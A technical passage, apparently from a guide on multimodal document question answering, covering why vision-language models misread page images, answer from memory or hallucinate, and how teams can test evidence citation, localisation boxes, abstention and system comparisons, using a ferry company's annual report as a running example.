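The crops recovered 92% and 87% of the gain from the selected text. They were no sharper than the pages, so the model could evidently read the words but failed to find them among 16 dense pages. The boxes didn't help it find them. The unselected text of all 16 pages helped most, so the same model could find the evidence in text, which suggests that the difficulty is specific to images.

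Models also make more mistakes when text in an image is hard to read. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' performance on plain text and on pictures of the same text. On knowledge questions, accuracy was 15.2 points lower on average with the pictures, but the gap nearly disappeared with larger or more standard fonts. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning can also close the gap.

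Xia and colleagues drew their own questions from text passages, so those questions favour text. On MMLongBench-Doc, which has more charts and figures, adding text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or figure. A transcript of Calder's passenger chart would leave out the bars, so it could distract the model from the picture.

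Other evidence suggests that adding text doesn't always reduce accuracy on charts. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model received only the correct pages. Adding the full parsed text to the images raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.5% on charts and from 40.3% to 44.8% on figures. That model was larger, and it received whole pages of structured text instead of fragments of up to 300 characters. With the text alone, accuracy on charts was only 19.1%, so systems still need the image.

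### Larger models

None of the models in Xia and colleagues' tests had more than 8 billion parameters. On one-passage questions, the gain from the exact PDF text shrank from 36 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. A much larger model might gain little, but other studies suggest the problem persists.

In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the correct pages and varied only the number of visual tokens. Increasing that number from 1,000 to 32,000 per question raised accuracy on the SciEGQA test from 65.7% to 81.0%. Five earlier systems had used between 700 and 2,700. Accuracy rose even when Jo and colleagues shrank a page and then enlarged the blurred copy, which adds tokens but no detail.

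With the total fixed at 16,000 tokens, giving the model both whole pages and crops of the evidence raised accuracy from 80.0% to 83.7% on SciEGQA but lowered it from 55.2% to 52.6% on ViDoRe V3, perhaps because a crop can lose the heading or caption that explains it. Whole pages plus OCR text of the evidence did better than pages alone on both benchmarks, though the gain on ViDoRe V3 was too small to be certain. A complete version of the system, which chooses the regions itself, raised accuracy from 69.2% to 78.1% on SciEGQA and from 46.6% to 49.7% on ViDoRe V3, but used about five times as many tokens as the standard setting.

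The best evidence on the strongest models comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,452 questions written by people. Given the correct pages, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% and GPT-6 Astra 80.2%, with half credit for partly correct answers. Tables in financial reports were the hardest material, and the nine models averaged 28.9% on them. When GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, also received a hand-made transcript of the relevant tables, its score on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The gain isn't entirely due to easier reading, because the transcript identifies which tables matter, and an automatic parser would make mistakes that the human transcribers didn't. Even so, the result is a good reason to supply the table as text for a question like the one about Calder's fuel costs.

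*DocScope* (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the correct pages, then the coordinates of the evidence, and finally the facts it contained. Extracting the facts was the main bottleneck, whereas Xia and colleagues found that the main problem was locating the evidence. The two results may be compatible, because coordinates, much like the red boxes Xia and colleagues used, still leave the model to find the region in the full image. Neither experiment rules out a benefit from better localisation when the system uses it to crop the image.

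Adding OCR text to page images doesn't help every large model. In tests by Pottanigari and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on support articles from 67.7% to 73.3% when the model received only the correct pages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On whole documents from MMLongBench-Doc, Gemini's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. With only the correct pages, supplying both formats cost 1.3 cents per question, compared with 0.9 cents for images alone.

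A model can also choose its own crops. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) built an agent with six tools for searching and for opening pages, tables and figures. They compared it on MMLongBench-Doc with giving the model a fixed set of pages. The agent did worse with 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, about as well with a 27-billion-parameter model, and better with Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a team using a small model is probably better off having its software make the crops.

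### Answering from memory

A model that recognises the subject of a picture can often answer a question about it without examining the picture. For example, it has learned in training that dogs have four legs, so when asked how many legs a dog in a picture has, it may answer "four" even if the picture shows a different number.

*CounterCount* (2026) tests how well models count parts in pairs of synthetic images, one normal and one with an altered number of parts. Across 16 models, accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. When models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number. People were nearly perfect on both.

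*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports even worse results on edited images. On counting questions, GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered correctly 15.1% of the time and gave the answer that prior knowledge would suggest 84.5% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right 13.0% of the time, slightly less often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

These tests exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because most photographs show the usual number of legs. The problem matters more when a document differs from what the model learned. Suppose Calder corrected its 2024 fuel costs from £41.3 million to £43.1 million. A model trained on the original report might repeat the old number even when given the corrected page.

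An answer that stays the same when the evidence changes is a strong sign that the model is answering from memory. To check for this, a team can edit a number in a few test pages and ask the same questions again. It can also ask the questions without the document, as Sourati and colleagues did. None of their models scored above 21.4% that way, so memory alone can't explain the high scores on that test.

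In the CounterCount experiments, models relied more on the image when the prompt warned that the count might be unusual or when they could reason before answering. The warning adds few tokens, but it could lead a model to treat ordinary pictures as unusual, so tests of the warning should include them too. Reasoning takes more time and tokens.

### When text and image disagree

If OCR drops the decimal point in Calder's 41.3, the page image still shows it, so a model given both the OCR text and the image has to resolve the conflict.

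In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models often relied on the text accompanying an image even when the text was wrong. They gave ten models images with descriptions that led to a wrong answer, and warned them that the text might contain errors. On questions about documents, the false text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 90.5% to 57.5%, but Claude Sonnet's only from 87.0% to 84.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that this bias toward text arises because these models are built on language models, which learn from far more text than images.

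The bias toward text was stronger when the text was more relevant to the question, which is the kind of text a search returns. It was also stronger when the text came before the image, though this was tested in only one model. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered the share of conflicts in which it followed the text from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Training worked much better. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, including some with false or irrelevant text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about everyday photographs rose from 50.8% to 82.7% when the added text was false. However, the model also made less use of correct text, and its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.8% to 87.0%. Its accuracy on images without added text fell by 1.3 points.

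The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble with conflicting text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, where photographs had been taken. They then edited signs in the photographs to suggest a different place. The median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of the guesses fell within 50 kilometres of the false location. Removing the original signs also made the guesses worse, so ignoring all text would not solve the problem.

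*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models may also resolve a conflict differently when the same evidence arrives as an image instead of text. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the correct passage better when that passage was an image and the others were text, especially when it was in the middle of the list. Turning a passage into an image could draw a model's attention to it, but can also make the text harder to read.

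When OCR text and a page image disagree, the image is usually the better guide because the text was extracted from it. In other conflicts the image may be wrong, for example because it is blurred or out of date. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) warns against always trusting the image and suggests that a system may need to report the disagreement, ask for clarification or decline to answer. A team can detect many conflicts by asking the question once with the text and once with the image, and can have a person check any answers that differ. This doubles the number of model calls, so it makes most sense for important numbers. Anyone who can add documents to a collection can also plant false ones that mislead retrieval.

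### Objects that aren't there

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) defines multimodal hallucination as generated content that the visual input doesn't support. In one form, object hallucination, a model describes something absent from the picture, such as a ferry at an empty pier. One likely cause is reliance on prior knowledge, which also affects counting. Piers and ferries often appear together, so a model may describe a ferry when the picture shows only a pier.

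The edited-image tests in *Seeing What Is Actually There* include questions about whether an object exists. GPT-5 answered 57.7% of them correctly and gave the expected but wrong answer to 36.5%. The second figure is an upper limit on invented objects, since a model can also overlook an object that is there. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the expected wrong answer to 62.1% of these questions, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so for 23.1%. Using a larger model may therefore be a good way to reduce invented objects, even though it didn't help with counting.

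In a document, this error might appear as a specific detail that nobody can find on the page, such as a legend entry or table row. Researchers have reduced hallucination by changing how a model chooses its next word or by altering its internal calculations, but both methods usually require access to the model itself. A team using a hosted model can ask it where the object is, crop that region and ask a second model what it shows. This adds a model call for each detail checked, and the two models may share biases that lead them to the same mistake.

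### Charts and spatial relations

To answer the question about Calder's northern routes, a model has to match each colour to the legend, connect the bars to the right quarter and compare their heights. Each step depends on where things are in the image.

Recent models sometimes handle charts better than other material. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tested eight models on long documents, and most did best on chart reading. They did worst on questions that combined text and charts. Sourati and colleagues found tables harder than charts for all nine models they tested. On charts, those models scored 13.0 points lower on analytical questions than on descriptive ones, but simple comparisons were no harder than descriptions.

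Combining evidence seems to be a more persistent difficulty. *Locating Failure* compared questions that need one source with questions that need several. Between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.4% on single-source questions and from 29.0% to 49.9% on multi-source questions, so the gap between the two kinds of question did not close.

When a model misreads a chart, it often gives a believable number from the wrong place, such as the neighbouring bar or the other series. *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a case in which the system found the right page but read the wrong panel of a large infographic. Enlarging the correct panel should help if the crop includes the axes and legend; a crop of Calder's bars, for example, would be useless without the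 legend. Asking the model to state the series, the axis and both values before making the comparison adds a few tokens but makes it easier for a person to see which step went wrong.

Photographs can also be ambiguous about where things are, because one object may hide another or the camera angle may mislead. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) let models decline to answer spatial questions, then measured what share of their refusals were appropriate and what share of the difficult cases they refused. No model scored above 55% on both. When an object is hidden, giving the model a second photograph from another angle is safer than asking it to reason harder about the first.

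### Near-miss pages

A near-miss page is about the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. Calder's 2023 annual report would have a fuel table that looks almost identical to the one for 2025, so a model could easily take its answer from the wrong report.

The *Locating Failure* experiments gave models every page of evidence plus up to 18 other pages from the same document, starting with those the search ranked highest. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2%, and Gemma 3 12B's fell from 46.1% to 31.4%. The first three extra pages lowered accuracy the most. Each further batch corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, so average accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change.

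The extra pages made the input both longer and more confusing, so either or both could explain these results. *MUDDLE* (2026) describes a way to separate the two causes by comparing two or four near-miss documents with the same number of random ones. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that similarity is the main cause, because adding text from an unrelated document to the page images had no detectable effect.

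Stronger models seem less easily distracted. Sourati and colleagues compared models' accuracy when given the correct pages with their accuracy when given the top three search results. When those three results included all the evidence, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost little accuracy relative to the correct pages, while the older Gemini 2.5 models still lost a lot. The Gemini models often cited the right page but extracted the wrong value, so a correct citation is weak evidence that the value is right. Another sign of misreading is an answer of the right kind from the wrong year, company or table.

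Leaving out a necessary page does more harm than adding an irrelevant one, which limits how much sending fewer pages can help. On questions with evidence on several pages, removing one of those pages lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%. If 18 extra pages lower accuracy by 11 points and a missing page lowers it by 21 to 23, the extra pages are worth sending only if they supply missing evidence for about half of the questions. This estimate is rough because the two losses come from different sets of questions, but it favours a good reranker and a short list of pages over a long list.

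Another option is to keep the page but hide the irrelevant parts. Jo and colleagues painted everything outside the evidence white, which raised accuracy on SciEGQA from 80.0% to 82.0% without using more tokens. But they used human labels to locate the evidence, and a system that had to locate it itself could paint over the answer by mistake.

### Writing down the evidence first

In *VisRAG2.0*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, EVisRAG, to select evidence before answering. It first describes the retrieved pages, then notes what is relevant on each one or writes that nothing is, and then reasons from those notes to an answer. Given Calder's 2023 and 2025 reports, it should dismiss the first and copy the fuel figure from the second.

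The first stage of training used 60,000 examples from a larger model. Sun and colleagues kept an example only if its answer was correct and it identified the right pages. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 4,000 harder examples. The reward for good notes affected only the part of the output that described the evidence, and the reward for a correct answer affected only the reasoning and the answer, so a lucky answer didn't reinforce bad notes.

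These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks, which count a refusal as correct when the retrieved pages lack the evidence:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.2% |
| Same model, told to note evidence first, without training | 62.4% |
| Same model, trained with ordinary reasoning | 67.1% |
| Same model, trained to note evidence first | 69.9% |
| Same, with separate rewards for notes and answer | 74.9% |
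| Qwen3-VL-8B, without this training | 72.7% |

Writing the notes first accounts for only 2.8 points of the gain from training, and rewards for the notes add another 5.0. A newer model without this training came within a few points of the full system. The instruction alone added about 8 points, so it makes sense to try that first.

The gain may not carry over to other documents. In Jo and colleagues' tests, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% on SciEGQA, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.0%. The two models used different search set-ups, so the training may not explain the lower score, but a team should test the model on its own pages before adopting it. Most of the extra work is in the training. The running time on one benchmark was only slightly longer, at about 100 seconds compared with 90 to 95. The notes also let a person see whether the model copied the wrong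 number or reasoned badly from the right one.

### Answering when the evidence is missing

Sometimes a model should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. If someone asks what Calder spent on fuel in 2019 and the report covers only 2024 and 2025, the model should say that it can't tell. But the question implies that an answer exists, and a fuel table for other years makes it seem that the report contains one.

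Models abstain more readily when evidence is obviously missing. In one set-up in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the system abstained on 86.4% of questions when the evidence was absent, but on only 26.2% when part of the image was masked. Partly relevant search results may also make models less likely to abstain. *XL-DocBench* (2026) reports that a retrieval system using GPT-5.4 handled only 22.0% of unanswerable questions correctly, while several models that received the document's OCR text directly exceeded 78%.

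The simplest remedy is to tell the model to decline when the evidence is missing, but then it also declines questions that it could have answered. The *Locating Failure* experiments measured both effects for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Instruction | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 6.2% | 52.5% |
| Decline if the evidence is missing | 74.6% | 27.7% | 41.4% |
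| Same, but reason first | 85.5% | 19.9% | 53.0% |

Whether the plain instruction helps depends on how many questions are unanswerable. The overall share of correct responses is

$$A=(1-u)\,a+u\,r$$

where $u$ is the share of questions that are unanswerable, $a$ is the accuracy on answerable questions and $r$ is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. With the numbers above, the plain instruction raises $A$ only if more than about 28% of the questions are unanswerable. It may still be worthwhile below that if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal, as it might for a maintenance engineer.

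Having Qwen3-VL-8B reason before answering improved its result at any value of $u$, but this takes longer, and the model still declined a fifth of the answerable questions. Reasoning before answering helped Gemma 3 much less. The share of answerable questions it declined fell from 35.1% to 32.5%, and it also declined slightly fewer of the unanswerable ones. Teams therefore need to test the prompt wording on the model they plan to use.

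*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many benchmarks ask a model to judge whether a question is answerable, which doesn't show whether it would abstain unprompted. In one benchmark that blanked out table cells, a classifier could identify the unanswerable cases over 99% of the time without seeing the question. More natural tests ask for something the documents could plausibly contain but don't, such as data for a year just outside the report's range. Tests should also include answerable questions about the same table, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

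## Checking that an answer rests on its evidence

Suppose a system answers that Calder's northern routes were busier than its southern routes in the third quarter of 2025, and cites page 23 of the annual report. There are three things to check:

- Is the answer right?
- Does the cited source support it?
- Did the model use that source?

An answer can pass one check and fail another:

| What the model did | Right | Supported by the citation | Used the cited source |
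|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the bars on page 23, answered "third" and cited page 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the bars on page 23, answered "third" and cited the chairman's letter | Yes | No | No |
| Guessed "third" because ferries are busy in summer, and cited page 23 because of the chart's title | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correctly read a faulty chart in an early draft of the report, answered "second" and cited the draft | No | Yes | Yes |
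| Confused the two colours on page 23, answered "first" and cited page 23 | No | No | Yes |

Whether the model used the source is the hardest to check, because a guess and a careful reading can produce the same words.

"Grounding" can mean that the evidence supports the answer, but many papers use it to mean localisation, which is marking exactly where the evidence is on the page. Correct localisation doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the answer, because a model can mark the right chart and still misread it.

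### Citing a document, a page or a region

If an answer cites the whole Calder report, the reader has 120 pages to search, but a citation to page 23 is enough for most people to find the passenger chart. On a page full of small tables, a box around the relevant region saves more time, and it lets software crop the evidence and show it beside the answer.

Researchers score a box by how much it overlaps one drawn by a person. The two usual measures are intersection over union (IoU) and F1:

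$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area the model marked, $B$ is the area the person marked, $A\cap B$ is the area they share, and $A\cup B$ is the total area they cover. Suppose a person draws a 16 by 10 centimetre box around the chart, and the model draws one the same size but 4 centimetres too far to the right. The boxes share 120 square centimetres and cover 200 in total, so the IoU is 0.6 and the F1 is 0.75. Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

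Both measures fall sharply when the boxes differ in size. If a person marks the whole fuel table (160 square centimetres) and the model marks only the cell with 41.3 (1 square centimetre), the F1 is 0.01, even though most readers would find the model's box more useful.

### How well models mark their evidence

For ViDoRe V3, Loison and colleagues had people draw boxes around the evidence for each question. They then gave two models the same candidate pages and told them to include boxes in their answers. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored an F1 of 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.065, while annotators scored 0.602 against each other.

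One to three people annotated each question. The scoring compared the model's boxes with each annotator's separately and kept the highest F1, so a model was not penalized for matching only one of them. The annotators usually agreed on the content but not on how much of its surroundings to include, which is why they scored only 0.602 against each other. A model that agreed with them equally well would also score about 0.6.

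The models scored far below even that, though partly because of how they reported locations. Gemini's page numbers were often off by one, with coordinates that fit the adjacent page. The prompt numbered pages from zero, which may have caused some of these errors. Gemini also tended to box single cells or lines where people boxed whole sections. On pages where the annotators agreed closely, Qwen3-VL scored 0.311 and Gemini 0.208. The larger problem was that the models missed evidence. People marked about 43% of the pages, and the models marked only about two in five of those.

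Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones do much better on a different test. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,897 questions about PDFs that average 41 pages. The correct boxes come from a parser and surround whole elements, such as a paragraph or a table, which leaves less room for disagreement about size. A response passes only if a judge model rates the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the citations either match at least 60% of the crucial elements or are rated at least 4 out of 5 by the judge for how well they support the answer.

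| Model | Average answer score | Responses with answer and citation both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models answer about equally well but differ greatly in their citations, so a team that needs checkable answers can't choose a model by its answer scores. Citations of the wrong page or element account for 35% to 52% of failures, carelessly drawn boxes account for only 1% to 5%, and the rest are wrong answers. One weakness of the test is that Qwen3-VL-235B was both the judge and one of the models tested.

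### Training a model to mark its source

In *VISA*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model to write the answer, the number of the source document and the corners of a box around the evidence, all as ordinary text. Their main training set used questions people typed into Google and the Wikipedia pages that answered them. They took the exact position of the relevant paragraph, list or table from each page's code.

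Drawing correct boxes required training. Without it, Qwen2-VL-72B, a 2024 model, answered 60.4% of the Wikipedia questions correctly but drew a correct box for only 1.5%. A trained model with 7 billion parameters answered 65.2% correctly and drew a correct box for 54.2%. The same model trained without boxes answered 67.6% correctly, so learning to draw them lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

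Those results are for a single document that contained the answer. When two similar but wrong documents were added, the share of correct boxes fell to 37.7%. In a sample of 50 errors, 43 boxes were in the wrong section. Training on one layout also transferred poorly to others. A model trained on Wikipedia pages drew correct boxes for 27.8% of questions about medical papers, and one trained on the papers did so for 0.2% of questions about Wikipedia pages.

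More varied training data seems to help. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 285,000 questions from five collections, including slides, scanned documents and web pages. Averaged over seven test sets, the box score of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 14.9 to 65.6, while its answer accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% to 58.5%. On two sets of long documents absent from the training data, the box score rose from 19.8 to 69.4 and from 14.9 to 66.7. Some of this gain may come from learning what size of box the test expects, but the model's scores before this training were low enough that a large real improvement is also possible.

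*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a system that reduces the need for labelled boxes by turning a model's quotations into crops of the page. A judge scores the crops on whether they support the answer and include all the evidence it needs. Those scores guide the training. *Look as You Think* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a region to each step of its reasoning, which would let a reader see where the reasoning went wrong.

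### Reusing the retriever's patch scores

A late-interaction retriever already compares each part of a page with the question, and a system can use those comparisons to pick out a region without training anything. Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, gives each patch the score of its best match with any word of the question. OCR software divides the page into regions, and each region receives a weighted average of its patches' scores:

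$$\mathrm{rel}(q,r)=\frac{\sum_j w_{rj}\,\max_i s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{rj}}$$

- $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between word $i$ of question $q$ and patch $j$.
- $w_{rj}$ is the overlap between region $r$ and patch $j$, measured by IoU.

In the "northern quarter" example from "Searching images of pages", the legend and the quarter names each had a best match of 0.96, and the heading's was 0.60. If the OCR software puts the legend and quarter names in one region, that region scores 0.96 and ranks above the heading.

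Georgiou tested several versions of this method on 1,619 questions about scientific papers, always supplying the correct page. With a 4-billion-parameter retriever, the chosen region had an IoU of at least 0.5 for 59.7% of questions. An 8-billion-parameter retriever did no better. Results ranged from 78.1% on electrical engineering papers to 28.7% on mathematics papers.

Georgiou attributes 85% of the failures to OCR that produced no suitable region, but that figure covers only 487 of the 652 misses. In the other 165, a suitable region was selected but didn't rank first. Together with the ranking failures among the 487, these make up more than a third of all misses, so better OCR would not solve the whole problem.

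Patch scores show which part of a page resembles the question. They can't show whether the language model used that part, because the retriever calculates them before the model writes anything. They are useful for highlighting a likely region for the reader or cropping it for the model, but not for verifying an answer.

### Choosing evidence among distractors

A model also has to decide which of the retrieved items to cite. Dong, Chang and colleagues built a test of this, MMDocRAG, with 4,055 questions (*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering*). In its harder version, the model receives 12 passages and 8 images. On average, fewer than three of these 20 items are relevant, and the rest only look relevant. The model has to write an answer that includes the relevant images and cites the relevant passages.

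The score is again F1, but it counts items instead of area. If three items are relevant and a model cites four, two of them correctly, its F1 is 2×2/(3+4) = 0.57. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored highest at 70.2 out of 100, while two groups of annotators scored about 90 when compared with each other. GPT-4.1 was much better at choosing images (80.7) than passages (52.0). Models chose relevant items most often when those items came first in the list, so a team running such a test should shuffle the order.

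Fine-tuning raised the overall score of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 16.6 to 58.6. But the share of relevant passages it cited fell from 11.0% to 3.3%, so it had mostly learned to cite images, which the overall score alone would not reveal.

The main results assume that the search always finds the evidence. With a real search that found 71% of the evidence, GPT-4.1's selection score fell from 70.2 to 54.4, and a judge's rating of its answers fell from 4.14 to 3.53 out of 5. Combining four retrievers and rewording the questions raised the share of evidence found to 85% and the selection score to 59.9.

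### Removing and swapping the evidence

To find out whether a model used an image, a team can change the image and see what happens to the answer. For Calder's passenger chart, the test has four runs:

1. Run the system normally and record which pages it retrieves.
2. Remove the chart by blanking it out. The model should now decline to answer.
3. Swap it for a similar chart in which the northern routes lead in the second quarter. The model should now answer "second".
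4. Supply only page 23, the oracle context, to test reading without search.

Blanking out part of a page can affect a model's output even if that part is irrelevant, so the removal test needs a control, such as blanking out a different region of similar size. De Grandis and colleagues masked either the evidence or a random region and measured the probability that InternVL2.5 assigned to the known answer. Masking the evidence cut the probability of each token to about 49% of its original value on average, compared with about 84% for a random region.

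Removal can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a sentence repeats what the chart shows, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) makes the related point that a caption or nearby text can often contain the answer to a question meant to require a figure. It therefore checks "pixel-only" questions against all the text the retriever can reach.

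Swapping the chart gives clearer evidence than removing it because the model still receives a normal page. The new chart has to appear to answer the question, so its title should still say 2025. The team also has to replace any OCR text or description of the old chart, or the test will measure how the model handles a conflict between the text and the image. One question isn't enough, since a model guessing among four quarters would match the new chart 25% of the time. If the answers match the new chart on 34 of 40 such questions, the model is clearly using the images.

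Together, the runs suggest which step to fix:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The search missed the evidence, and the answer is right with oracle context | Search |
| The search found the evidence, but the answer is right only with oracle context | Distraction by the other retrieved pages |
| The answer is wrong even with oracle context | Reading or reasoning, or conversion if the model received extracted text |
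| The answer stays right after the removal | Memory, a guess, or a second copy of the evidence |
| The answer stays the same after the swap | The model isn't using the image |
| The answer follows the swap, but the citation points elsewhere | Citation |

The team should report results separately for text, tables and figures, and for questions where the search succeeded or failed. Suppose a system answers 19 of 30 figure questions correctly, or 63%. If the search found the figure for 20 of the 30 questions and the model answered 15 of those correctly, the other 4 correct answers came without the figure. So at most 15 of the 30 answers, or 50%, are both correct and based on the retrieved evidence. "Why models misread evidence they have been given" covers the causes of reading errors.

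### Comparing two versions of a system

Suppose a team adds page images to its text system and runs both versions on the same 200 questions. The old version gets 120 right and the new one gets 138, a gain of 9 percentage points. The new version corrects 30 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 12 questions wrong that the old version got right.

The other 158 questions can't show which version is better, because both versions got them right or both got them wrong. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 42 that changed:

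$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|30-12|-1)^2}{30+12}=\frac{289}{42}\approx6.9$$

Here $b$ is the number of answers fixed and $c$ is the number broken. Subtracting 1 corrects for small counts, and without it the statistic would be 7.7. A value of 6.9 gives a p-value of about 0.009, which means that if the change made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen in about 9 out of 1,000 such tests.

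The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points. Using the same questions for both versions makes the evidence for a gain much stronger. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 200 questions and got the same two scores, the p-value would be about 0.06.

The test assumes the questions are independent. If 20 of the 30 fixed answers depend on one table, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. Trying ten settings and testing only the best also makes a chance result more likely, so the team should confirm that setting on new questions. It should also read the 12 broken answers, because the system may have become worse on contracts even if it improved on charts.

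### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these tests use a language model to mark the answers, and its mistakes usually make a real improvement look smaller. If $a$ is the true accuracy, the judge reports

$$a'=a\,s+(1-a)\,f$$

where $s$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With $s$ = 0.95 and $f$ = 0.2, a system that improves from 60% to 70% appears to improve from 65% to 72.5%. If the judge is more lenient with one version, perhaps because its answers are longer, it can also create a gain that doesn't exist.

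Loison and colleagues ran their judge, GPT-5.2, five times on the same answers, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. This consistency rules out random marking, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent. GPT-5.2 also marked its own answers along with those of other models.

In the comparison above, a person should mark at least the 42 changed answers without knowing which version wrote them. If that person rejected 6 of the 30 supposed improvements, the counts would become 24 and 12, and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. A sample of the other 158 is worth marking too, because the judge may have missed some changes.

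### Questions that are too easy

A question that a model can answer without the documents doesn't test retrieval. A team can find such questions by first asking every question without documents, then drop the ones the model gets right. How many questions this removes depends heavily on the model. In Loison and colleagues' tests on ViDoRe V3, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 21.5% of the questions without documents and GPT-5 answered 42.9%. A team should therefore use the strongest model it can, and repeat the check when it changes models.

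Retrieval can also be too easy if question writers reuse the page's wording, as SQuAD's annotators probably did. On ViDoRe V3, one retriever had an nDCG@10 of 0.726 on questions people wrote while looking at the page, 0.565 on questions people wrote from only a summary, and 0.521 on questions a model wrote from a summary. The questions written while looking at the page were easier in all seven categories, so the mix of question types doesn't explain the gap. They may also have been more specific, which would make them easier even without copied words.

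The synthetic questions were slightly harder than the human ones, so using a model to write questions isn't a problem in itself. The material given to the model matters more. For one of VISA's training sets, a model wrote questions about scientific papers in which the answer was already boxed. De Grandis and colleagues found that some of these questions mention the box, which nobody searching an archive would do.

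A team that needs synthetic questions can have the model write them from a summary, then have people discard any that sound unnatural. The team can also reword 50 of the remaining questions, keeping the meaning but avoiding the page's own terms, and run the search again. If recall drops sharply, the original questions made the search look better than it is.
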